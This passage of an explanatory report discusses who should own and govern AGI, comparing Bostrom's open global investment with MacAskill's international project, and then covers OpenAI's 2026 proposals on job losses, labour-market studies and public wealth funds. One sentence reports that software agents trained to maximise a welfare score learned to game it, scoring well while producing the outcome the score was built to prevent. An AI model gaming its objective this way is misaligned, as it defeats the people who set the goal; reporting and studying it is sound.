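3. The company would have stronger internal oversight than most large firms, for example a board that met more often. Ideally, non-profit organisations with a mission to benefit humanity would own a significant part of it.
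4. The host government would set safety rules and could stop the company from developing or selling a dangerous system. The two might also work together in a partnership.
5. Governments could add international agreements wherever they managed to reach them.

Bostrom doesn't choose between having one company and having several. The host government might subsidise a single company and obstruct its competitors, which would give that company time to be careful. Customers would probably pay less if there were several.

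Bostrom prefers open global investment to a new institution for three reasons. First, courts have enforced property rights for centuries, while nobody knows how a new agency would behave under pressure. Second, owners defend what they own, so a Chinese official or an American senator with shares would have a personal reason not to attack the company. Third, governments could start at once. When he wrote, anyone could already buy shares in Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, though their founders kept control. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, but large investors could negotiate a stake.

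He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is about 0.90 to 0.92. If the American government owned AGI on behalf of its citizens, the 4.2% of people who live in the United States would own all of it equally, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. By this measure, the stock market spreads ownership more widely than an American national project would. But a coefficient of 0.90 still means that most people own almost nothing.

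### One country under both plans

An invented example shows what each plan would mean for a populous country with little money. Suppose the world has 8 billion people in 200 countries, all in good standing, and AGI earns $10 trillion a year in profit. One country, Palmara, has 1.2 billion people, 15% of the world's population, but can afford only 0.2% of the shares.

Under Intelsat for AGI, Palmara would have:

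- 5% ÷ 200 = 0.025% from the part divided equally between countries
- 5% × 15% = 0.75% from the part divided by population
- 0.2% from the shares it bought

That makes 0.975%, or $97.5 billion a year, about $81 a person. Palmara would have no board seat even if its free shares counted as investment, because the threshold is 1%.

Under open global investment there are no free shares, so Palmara would have 0.2% and receive $20 billion, or about $17 a person. Its votes would depend on the kind of share. Bostrom suggests that ordinary shares might carry one vote, a second class ten votes and a third class, perhaps for founders, 1,000. Suppose the three classes make up 80%, 19% and 1% of the shares. For every 100 shares there would be:

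(80 × 1) + (19 × 10) + (1 × 1,000) = 1,270 votes

The owners of the top 1% of shares would cast 79% of the votes. If Palmara held ordinary shares, it would cast 0.016%.

| | Palmara's votes | Income a year | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every person | 15% | $1.5 trillion | $1,250 |
| Intelsat for AGI | at most 0.975%, no board seat | $97.5 billion | $81 |
| Open global investment, one vote per share | 0.2% | $20 billion | $17 |
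| Open global investment, three share classes | 0.016% | $20 billion | $17 |

Under Intelsat for AGI, Americans would receive about $15,000 each from their 52% share, but they would also have paid for more than half of the project.

Tax would further reduce Palmara's income from open global investment, as Bostrom acknowledges, because a company's profits are taxed mainly where it is based. At the American federal rate of 21%, the United States would collect $2.1 trillion and Palmara's dividend would fall to $15.8 billion. Members of an intergovernmental project would be better able to negotiate an exemption.

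But a country can gain from lower prices as well as from shares. Suppose several companies competed under open global investment, and competition passed half the profit on to customers. If Palmara's people and firms made 3% of all purchases, they would save $150 billion a year, more than the country would earn in dividends from either plan. Intelsat helped poor countries in a similar way. However, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites estimates that poorer countries have less of the infrastructure they need to benefit from AI, so 3% may be too high. MacAskill's project could also charge low prices, but as a monopoly it would not have to.

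### Votes by money and votes by population

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank give more votes to the countries that pay more. About 20% of international organisations in the decades after 1945 used weighted votes, 45% gave each country an equal vote and decided by majority, and 35% required unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Powerful countries are more willing to join an organisation with weighted votes, but its weaker members are easier to exploit. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, did not adopt weighted voting and has never had the United States as a member.

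MacAskill calls his own list of nine founding countries "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Together they have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. He defends the list by arguing that the likely alternative is the United States deciding everything alone.

That defence becomes more important if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it would in effect be a world government. It gives several reasons why such a government should still not have one vote per person. The United States would not agree to it. A country could also win control by increasing its population, especially by creating digital minds. And in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared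 with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

The argument about multiplying populations supports fixing each country's votes in advance, which the note also recommends, but it doesn't support basing them on money. Governments could fix the votes according to population in 2026, and nobody could then gain votes by having more children or copying software. The survey is a better reason to worry about a global vote, but 31% is a large minority, and most of the power in MacAskill's coalition would belong to one country. If the United States stopped being democratic, its 52% would still decide all ordinary business.

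Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million people would increase the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from there to all of humanity would add only one or two. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many different moral views would influence the future, but it is a poor answer to someone in Palmara who objects that other people are risking her life without asking her, since that remains true however many foreigners have a vote. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which studies essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a similar criticism of the companies. The essays present poor people in developing countries as beneficiaries of AGI but give them no part in deciding which risks are acceptable.

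One compromise between the two extremes would be to borrow a voting rule from the World Bank's agency for insuring foreign investments, which gives its members extra votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. An AGI project could use this rule only for major decisions and leave daily business to the United States. The United States might refuse, but MacAskill is asking it to let eight foreign governments switch off its data centres, which seems a bigger concession.

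Another possibility is quadratic voting, which Posner and Sykes propose in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* after finding every major voting system unsatisfactory. A member pays the square of the number of votes it wants, so 10 votes cost 100 units. If a country spent 100 times as much as Palmara, it would get only 10 times as many votes. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for governments to adopt.

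### People with nothing to invest

Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence over a company they could not afford to buy into. He argues that they would have even less under the realistic alternatives, an American government project or a private company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for people who are too poor to buy their own, and let them vote on how the votes attached to those shares are cast.

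This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers a national project. It is less satisfactory by the standard of Bostrom's 2020 paper, which gives the girl in the Azerbaijani village a claim on the benefits. Open global investment would allow her to buy a share, but that is of little use if she has no money. The people with the most to lose are also likely to run out of money before they can invest. The payroll clerk in Nairobi would need to buy shares while she still had a salary, and Kenya's government would need to buy them before the price rose.

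MacAskill's reserved shares do better here because they are free. In the invented world of 200 countries, Kenya, with about 57 million people, would receive $2.5 billion a year from the part split equally among countries and $3.6 billion a year from the part split by population, or about $106 a person. This is much less than a salary, and the money would go to Kenya's government, which would not have to give the clerk any of it.

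Others object to how much the richest owners would gain. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on a later version of Bostrom's paper, had refused to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to add to the risk of extinction. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Dai thinks the plan would legitimise an enormous reward for people who made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers that these people followed the rules of the time, and that society should be slow to confiscate what they earned. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates near 100%, which would amount to seizing the company.

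Other countries would have no right to that revenue, and the promises that reassure investors might also keep tax rates low. If the United States pledged never to impose a punitive tax on the company, it would protect the founders' much larger holding as well as Palmara's small one.

### If the host country takes over

Foreign shareholders in an AGI company would be relying on the United States not to seize it, however valuable it became. Bostrom argues that American property law would protect them better than a treaty would. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop. Even a ratified treaty can be overridden in American courts by a later act of Congress. Property is safer because the Fifth Amendment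 requires the government to pay fair compensation for anything it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

But compensation replaces lost money without restoring lost control. Bostrom gives the example of the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty guaranteed to the Sioux and the United States seized after prospectors found gold there. In 1980, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. A government that seized a superintelligence could likewise compensate the shareholders and keep the system, and no later payment would give Palmara a say in what the system did.

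Bostrom therefore adds physical protection. The company could put data centres in several countries or, as in Plan A, make them depend on coded signals from other governments. Under a two-thirds rule, no single government could stop the project, but a large group could halt it if the United States broke its promises. This is close to MacAskill's plan for switches, and Washington may not allow either. One commenter asked whether the model would work in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would still be attractive if investors had reliable assurances, but that weaker property rights make one less likely to exist.

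### Shareholders and safety

A company that answers to investors has a reason to release a system before it is safe. Bostrom's main reply is that either the company's board or the government could block a risky release, whereas in a government project the same people would build the system and approve it. MacAskill's international project would give other countries a say in the government's decision, but all of them would earn money from the release.

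Spreading shares widely might make a company more cautious. Suppose that skipping a safety test would raise its share price by 10% and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. Someone with $5,000 in shares would gain $500. If she valued her life at $10 million, the added risk would cost her $10,000, so she should vote for the test. A founder with $100 billion in shares would gain $10 billion. Ordinary owners would be more cautious, but holders of shares with 1,000 votes each would outvote them. Many small investors also own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. Three of these managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

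Companies can try to protect their mission from investors, but the standard criticism, described in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), is that the people who guard the mission give in when the company needs to raise money. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, finds a related weakness at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both reduced the influence of ordinary shareholders but still depend on scarce staff who are paid partly in shares and on large technology companies for computing power. Those groups can push for profit as hard as shareholders do.

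The government's veto may weaken as well. Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares so that they will protect the company from seizure, but owning them would also give these people a reason to oppose a safety rule that lowered the share price. A senator who voted to halt training might lose a lot of money. Blind trusts, or a ban on share ownership by officials who regulate AI, would reduce the problem, but they would also remove some of the supporters the plan relies on.

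Forethought's deeper worry is that company law was never designed to control political power. If the first company to build superintelligence became stronger than the state, its chief executive might ignore the board, the shareholders and the regulators. Bostrom answers that he designed open global investment for the period before full superintelligence, and that people will be better able to plan for what follows once they get there. But the company would develop superintelligence in its own data centres, so its managers would probably be the first to know that this period had ended.

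## Jobs and working life: OpenAI's 2026 industrial policy paper

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper from April 2026, sets out what governments could do when AI begins to replace the paid work most people live on. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and wrote them mainly for the United States. They include a public wealth fund that would pay every citizen part of the gains from AI, but the largest group concerns work.

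### What OpenAI proposed for workers

The proposal that would probably reach the most people is a safety net that expands automatically. Governments would continuously measure how AI affects jobs and pay, and extra help would begin once those measures "exceed pre-defined thresholds", as Business Standard quotes the paper. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the help would include more flexible unemployment benefits, quick cash payments and training vouchers. Quartz reports that it would start without new legislation each time and wind down as the labour market recovered. This matters because legislatures are slow. In the summer of 2010, with American unemployment above 9%, Congress let extended benefits lapse for about seven weeks while it argued over renewing them.

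OpenAI also wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. According to NDTV, firms would have to maintain output and service, and those that managed it would make the shorter week permanent or let staff save up paid time off. Someone who does 40 hours' work in 32 has to produce 25% more per hour. If AI makes that possible in an office of 100 people, the office needs 3,200 hours of work a week instead of 4,000. The employer can give everyone Friday off, or dismiss 20 people and cut the wage bill by a fifth. A firm with aggressive competitors has an obvious reason to dismiss staff, so whether the proposal works depends on how large the government's incentives are.

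The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that more than 2.7 million British workers, almost 11% of the workforce, say they have a four-day week, though interest slowed after the large trials of 2022–23. Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?*, which makes the trade union case for shorter hours, cites North American trials after which 97% of employers kept the new schedule. But employers who expected a shorter week to fail had little reason to volunteer for a trial. Some work also can't be done in fewer hours. A hospital that needs a nurse at a bedside for 160 hours a week would have to employ five nurses for 32 hours each instead of four for 40, which would create a job but raise the wage bill by a quarter.

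OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes giving employees a formal role in deciding where their employer uses AI, starting with dangerous, repetitive or exhausting tasks. OpenAI also says AI should not increase workloads, limit workers' autonomy or undercut fair pay. How much influence employees would have depends on whether the employer can overrule them. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of an employee-elected works council before installing technology that can monitor staff, and an arbitration panel decides if the two sides cannot agree. OpenAI offers workers "formal input", which sounds more like a right to be consulted.

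Payroll taxes pay for most of Social Security, the American state pension. If total wages fell, there would be less money for pensions just as more people needed support, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* explains. OpenAI therefore suggests higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, taxes on companies' lasting profits from AI, and perhaps taxes on automated labour. Firms that kept and retrained their staff would get a tax incentive.

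Suppose an American firm replaces a worker earning $60,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000 a year. The worker and the firm had each paid 7.65% in payroll tax, or $9,180 together. The firm now saves $44,590 a year, including its share of that tax, and owes 21% of the saving, or $9,364, in corporate tax. This roughly replaces the lost payroll tax, but the government still loses about $5,000 in income tax from the worker. When the firm's rivals buy the same AI and cut their prices, the extra profit disappears, along with the tax on it. The gain then goes to customers, and only a tax on spending would reach it.

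OpenAI writes that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but the taxes it proposes would do little for Kenya, which charges foreign companies about 3% of their digital sales there. If the Nairobi firm that replaced its payroll clerk with software pays a Californian company $2,000 a year for it, Kenya would collect about $60.

### Setting the trigger

OpenAI leaves the thresholds for governments to choose. A useful starting point is a rule that the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 for sending people money automatically in a recession. Payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months.

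A hypothetical country has 10 million people in the labour force and 4% unemployment. When the signal appears, every unemployed person receives $1,000 a month on top of normal benefits. Payments start and stop two months after the average crosses the line, because it takes time to publish the figures and make the payments. The table compares a year in which AI keeps eliminating jobs with one in which a trade dispute closes some factories for a few months.

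| Month | AI job losses: unemployment | AI job losses: three-month average | Trade dispute: unemployment | Trade dispute: three-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| January | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| February | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| March | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| April | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| May | 5.5% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
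| June | 5.8% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% |

Nobody can tell the two years apart until March. With a half-point threshold, the signal appears in March of both years, and payments begin in May. If AI did not cause the rise in unemployment, the signal is a false alarm. In that case, unemployment is nearly back to normal by the time the money arrives, and three months of payments cost about $1.2 billion.

A threshold of one full point prevents the false alarm, since the average in the trade dispute never exceeds 4.7%. But in the AI year it delays the signal until May and the first payment until July. About 550,000 people miss a payment in May and 580,000 in June, for a total of $1.1 billion, which is almost the same as the cost of the false alarm. The false alarm costs each person in the labour force about $120, though, while the late start costs someone without a job up to $2,000. Given these numbers,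 a government should accept some false alarms, especially since people who lose their jobs in a trade dispute need money too.

Sahm's signal can give false alarms. It appeared in the United States in the summer of 2024, but the economy kept growing. Sahm had warned that immigration might be raising unemployment without a recession, because it added people who were looking for work.

Deciding when to end the support is harder. Suppose AI pushes unemployment to 10% and it stays there. After about a year, the lowest rate in the previous 12 months is also 10%, so the gap is zero and the extra payments end while a million people are still out of work. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) argues that governments need different kinds of support for a short rise in unemployment and for a lasting shortage of jobs. The usual worry that generous benefits discourage people from working also matters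 less when there is little work to find.

A fixed level avoids the problem, but ordinary unemployment can reach it without AI being the cause. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different policies for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and some unprecedented level. At 5%, it recommends training grants and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. At 10%, the priority would be larger unemployment benefits, and the government might also encourage firms to automate more gradually. American unemployment has averaged about 5.7% since 1948, so a 5% threshold would have been met for most of that time, regardless of AI. In France, where the rate has rarely been below 7% since the early 1980s, it would have been met throughout that period.

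Wages are an even worse signal than unemployment. A firm with eight experienced employees on $60,000 and two juniors on $30,000 pays an average of $54,000. If AI replaces both juniors, the average rises to $60,000, and a trigger based on average pay would record an 11% raise. Something like this happened across the United States in April 2020, when average hourly pay jumped because so many low-paid people had lost their jobs.

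Another dispute is whether the trigger should depend on what caused the job losses. OpenAI's measures would include "indicators of regional or industry-specific displacement", according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. These could detect a collapse in translators' work that a national average would hide. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns against repeating Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme whose restrictive eligibility rules kept help from many displaced workers. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* would repair ordinary unemployment insurance instead, because nobody knows which jobs AI will affect. That seems the better foundation, though OpenAI is also funding a more targeted approach. It gave a grant to the Progressive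 Policy Institute to design "livelihood insurance", which OpenAI says would pay out after broad changes in an occupation.

### What the figures show so far

The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from the company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The study divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

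Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 81% of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. This is the 19% gap that newspapers report, and it does not mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

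Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap when the first version appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap has widened from 15% to 19% since July 2025, long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They therefore describe their findings as early signs and do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

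The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a similar study in October, using official records of hires and ended contracts from January 2019 to March 2026 (ChannelNews, *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*). Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 points, compared with 3.8 points for people over 50 (Journal du Net, *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*). For young software developers, the fall was 42%. Hires of all kinds fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the least exposed, so employers did not simply switch to temporary contracts.

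Yet Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that total employment in the French firms that use AI most has not fallen significantly compared with other firms. The two findings are consistent because fewer young people are leaving as well. Permanent contracts ended 23% less often in the exposed occupations. Suppose 30 of every 100 young employees used to leave each year and firms hired 30 replacements. With 28% fewer hires and 23% fewer departures, about 22 would arrive and 23 would leave. Headcount would barely change, but people leaving university would find far fewer openings.

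Statistics Canada found almost the reverse in labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from 2006 to August 2026. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the latest six months. In the jobs AI could most easily replace, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. The rate for coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% during the pandemic, when firms may have hired too many people.

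The three studies disagree partly because they define "young" differently. Only the Canadian figures include 16-year-olds, some of whom work in restaurants, which have problems unrelated to AI. ADP's records cover millions of employees but few small firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms throughout, which left out those that closed. The Canadian survey represents the whole country but may have too few people in each group to detect a modest effect. The studies also rated exposure to AI differently.

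Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, could not separate AI's effect on employment from the effects of the pandemic's aftermath, a rapidly changing population and trade tensions with the United States. The starting date also matters, because the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than others since 2019, although they were no more likely to have lost or left a job. In France, employment law makes permanent staff difficult to dismiss, which encourages firms to adjust by not hiring. The French study measured each firm's use of AI only in early 2026, after the gap in hiring had appeared.

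The three studies differ, but for a trigger it matters more that none found firms dismissing large numbers of people because of AI. In the United States and France, the change showed up in hiring. An unemployment rate can miss that, because a graduate who stops looking for work and goes back to university after 60 rejections does not count as unemployed. Benefits can miss it too. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of earnings over 12 months, so someone who has never been hired gets nothing. OpenAI's cash payments would help such people only if they did not depend on the same record.

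Announced layoffs are a poor measure of the jobs lost to AI. American employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, up from 4,247 in 2023, according to Kandasamy's *The Human Utility Factor* (2026). But they lay off roughly 1.7 million people every month in total. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), adds that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

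### If AI can do nearly all the work

These studies measure AI that replaces some tasks. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens when computers can do every task. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to grow, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while live theatre is probably supplementary. As computing power becomes abundant, firms automate every bottleneck, because a shortage there would hold back everything else. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

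Nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. That cost is whatever the chips could have earned doing something else, so wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. In a simplified version of the model:

output = a × (C + h × L)

Here C is the total computing power, L is the number of workers, h is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and a is the value each unit of computing power produces. Each worker earns a × h, and the labour share is h × L ÷ (C + h × L). Suppose this wage is $50,000. When the chips can do as much work as the whole population, workers receive half of national income. When they can do 99 times as much, workers receive 1%, although each still earns $50,000. If everybody then stopped working, output would fall by only 1%, which explains Restrepo's title.

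Better software lowers a worker's wage when AI improves at her job faster than at the other things the chips could be doing. If AI became twice as efficient at everything, it would take half as many chips to replace her, but each chip would be worth twice as much, so replacing her would cost the same.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate the simplest first. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, people always have harder ones to move to, and wages can rise forever as long as automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. If there is a hardest task and machines become able to do it, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation moves too fast, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs before firms have built the equipment to make them productive there.

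The result therefore depends on whether people run out of harder things to do. With superintelligence, hope for jobs would have to rest on physical work, the few intellectual tasks that people still did better, or customers who want a human being. Robots could take much of the physical work too. Demand for human beings might be larger than it looks, since people still pay to watch other people play chess decades after computers became better at it, but few chess players earn a living that way.

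Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning reach a hopeful answer by another route in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019). They show that when machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods, average wages rise in the long run. Investors keep building machines until the return on them falls back to normal, and the gains go to labour, the only input in the model that investors can't make more of. That assumption fails if AI can do any job, because building more AI then adds labour. It also fails if land or energy is scarce. Data centres need both, so wages might buy far more software but less food and heating.

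None of these models proves what will happen, but Restrepo's shows a gap in OpenAI's trigger. In his model, people could have jobs and steady wages while labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 1%. Unemployment and pay would look healthy, so no support would start. Anthropic suggests that governments also watch the labour share.

### What work gives besides pay

The classic study of life without work is of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist, studied the village with colleagues in the early 1930s. The unemployed had more time to read, but loans fell by about half, even after the library stopped charging for them. Many of the men lost track of time. Jahoda later argued that a job, even a bad one, gives people a structure for the day, regular contact with people outside the family,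 a part in some shared purpose, a status and a reason to be active.

The villagers were also extremely poor, so the study cannot separate the loss of work from the loss of pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the two in an experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, reported in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They gave some people paid work and others the same money without the work. Work improved mental wellbeing considerably, but the money alone did not. Two-thirds of those who worked were willing to continue for no pay. Refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so the effect might be smaller for people with friends nearby and other ways to spend their time.

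In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should be glad to lose their jobs, because work is bad for most people and getting worse. It puts them under an employer's power, leaves many of them insecure and takes up most of their waking life. He worries more about life outside work, where people's efforts will no longer make much difference to the world if AI also makes the scientific discoveries and solves the social problems. He considers whether people should merge with machines to keep up, and prefers a "virtual utopia" in which they devote themselves to games, crafts and communities of their own choosing.

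A chess club could supply nearly everything on Jahoda's list. It meets on Thursdays and ranks its players, and members notice when someone stays away. But nobody outside the club needs the games to be played. Danaher doesn't think this matters much, and some retired people would agree. Others miss being needed more than they miss the salary, and it is hard to see how a game could replace that.

OpenAI's cash payments and training vouchers don't address this directly. The 32-hour week does more, since it keeps people in their jobs and gives them a free day for the activities Danaher has in mind. But it would help less as AI improved. An office that needed only 400 hours of human work a week could give 100 people four hours each at full pay, but its owners would see little reason to keep paying them.

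The idea closest to Jahoda's concerns is to move people into childcare, elder care, teaching, health and community work, where others plainly need them. OpenAI also proposes a "family benefit" for people who look after relatives at home, which would give that work some official standing. However, care jobs are often badly paid, and a 50-year-old accountant may not want one or be good at it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* concedes that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed.

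A formal say over AI at work would also give employees some standing, but the strength of that say comes largely from their power to strike. In the economy Restrepo describes, a strike by everyone would cut output by only 1%, so employees would depend entirely on the law to make their say count.

### No limit on job losses

Kandasamy compared 32 sets of AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act, the American government's voluntary risk framework and AI companies' own safety policies. None sets a level of total job losses at which anyone must act. The AI Act, for example, strictly regulates software that screens job applicants, but an employer can comply fully and still eliminate thousands of jobs. These rules apply to one AI system at a time, whereas mass unemployment would result from many lawful decisions combined.

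This is less of an oversight than Kandasamy suggests, because other institutions already handle employment policy. American law requires the Federal Reserve to aim for maximum employment, and unemployment insurance has existed for 90 years. But these institutions respond to job losses and cannot slow automation itself. OpenAI's trigger has the same limitation, because it raises government spending when unemployment passes a threshold but doesn't require companies to change what they do.

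Kandasamy offers a formula to fill the gap. It multiplies scores for people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. From this he derives the minimum share of the working hours saved by automation that people must get back for family and rest for automation to do more good than harm. That minimum is about 24% with the values he lists for the United States, and near 42% in his simulations, which adjust some of those values. A regulator enforcing a limit would have to defend one of these numbers in court.

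He also trained software agents to maximise the score. They learned to score well with a lot of automation and little redistribution, the outcome he had designed the score to prevent. Any published threshold encourages similar behaviour. If extra taxes began when a firm's layoffs passed some number, the firm could cut jobs by not replacing people who left, as employers in France already seem to be doing for other reasons.

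### OpenAI's interest in the answer

OpenAI admits in the paper that the gains from AI could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI", but critics still doubt its motives. Lucia Velasco, an economist who formerly led AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the debate and that its proposals would leave it a great deal of freedom under rules it had helped to write. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper public relations that provides "cover for regulatory nihilism". He argues that changes this large need years of political work, and that describing them makes the company look responsible while nobody does that work. Even the pro-technology newsletter *Faster, Please!* describes the paper as serving a public relations purpose.

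The company's political record gives the critics some support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI pointed this out to Goldman. However, he thought the paper was a real improvement on the company's earlier ones and liked its ideas on audits and incident reports. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the proposals in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024. She thought the ideas were sound but that nobody had built the mechanisms to carry them out.

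Velasco and Feliz both still think the paper deserves attention, because governments are behind and somebody has to start. OpenAI has a conflict of interest, but the case for automatic support doesn't depend on who makes it, and the company is at least asking for higher taxes on AI profits, which would cost it money. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, and it has offered research grants of up to $100,000. Anthropic, which has the same conflict of interest, has committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

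Those sums pay for studies and fellowships, but the safety net itself would need an act of Congress. Leicht suggests that the industry spend its lobbying money on passing one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had met around two dozen senators by the time the paper came out. To show that Leicht was wrong, the company could tell those senators what unemployment rate should trigger the payments and how much of the cost it would pay.

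## Sharing the profits: a public wealth fund, the Windfall Clause and a rent-funded basic income

Larger unemployment benefits would replace part of a lost wage, but the profits from AI would still go to the people who own the companies. In the hypothetical country where the richest tenth receives 30% of all wages and 70% of all capital income, that tenth takes 66% of national income once AI has pushed the labour share down to 10%. Suppose the public owned a fraction x of all the capital and divided the income from it equally. The richest tenth would then receive:

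(10% × 30%) + (90% × (1 − x) × 70%) + (90% × x × 10%) = 66% − (54% × x)

If the public owned 5% of the capital, the richest tenth's share of income would fall only to about 63%. To bring it back to 46%, where it stood when workers received 60% of national income, the public would have to own 37% of all capital, including farms, shops and housing. Most current proposals offer much less.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

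The Public Wealth Fund in OpenAI's April 2026 paper would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth from AI. In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI suggests the fund buy "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and the firms that use their products. The government could then pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the first money should come from. It doesn't say how large the fund or the payments should be, who would run the fund, or how it would vote its shares.

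A fund that is meant to last can pay out only what it earns after inflation, and 4% of its value a year is a common rule of thumb. To pay 340 million people $1,000 a year at that rate, it would need:

(340 million × $1,000) ÷ 0.04 = $8.5 trillion

The American fund would be nearly four times the size of Norway's, the largest in the world, which Hill and Menke put at $2.2 trillion in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Norway has about 5.6 million people, so its fund holds almost $400,000 for each of them, while the American fund would hold $25,000 per person. Paying every American $1,000 a month would take a fund of $102 trillion, far more than all the companies on the American stock market were worth at the end of 2025.

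OpenAI has talked to White House officials for more than a year about donating 1–5% of its shares so that the fund would not need taxpayers' money, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Hill and Menke describe a larger plan of Altman's, under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each hand over 5%, worth about $800 billion in total. At a 4% payout, each American would receive $94 a year. The six companies would have to become more than ten times as valuable for that payment to reach $1,000.

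Altman's fund would also run out. Hill and Menke calculate that if the government sold a tenth of the shares every year while prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion in ten years, or about $4,100 a person. They would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose investments now bring the government more money than oil does.

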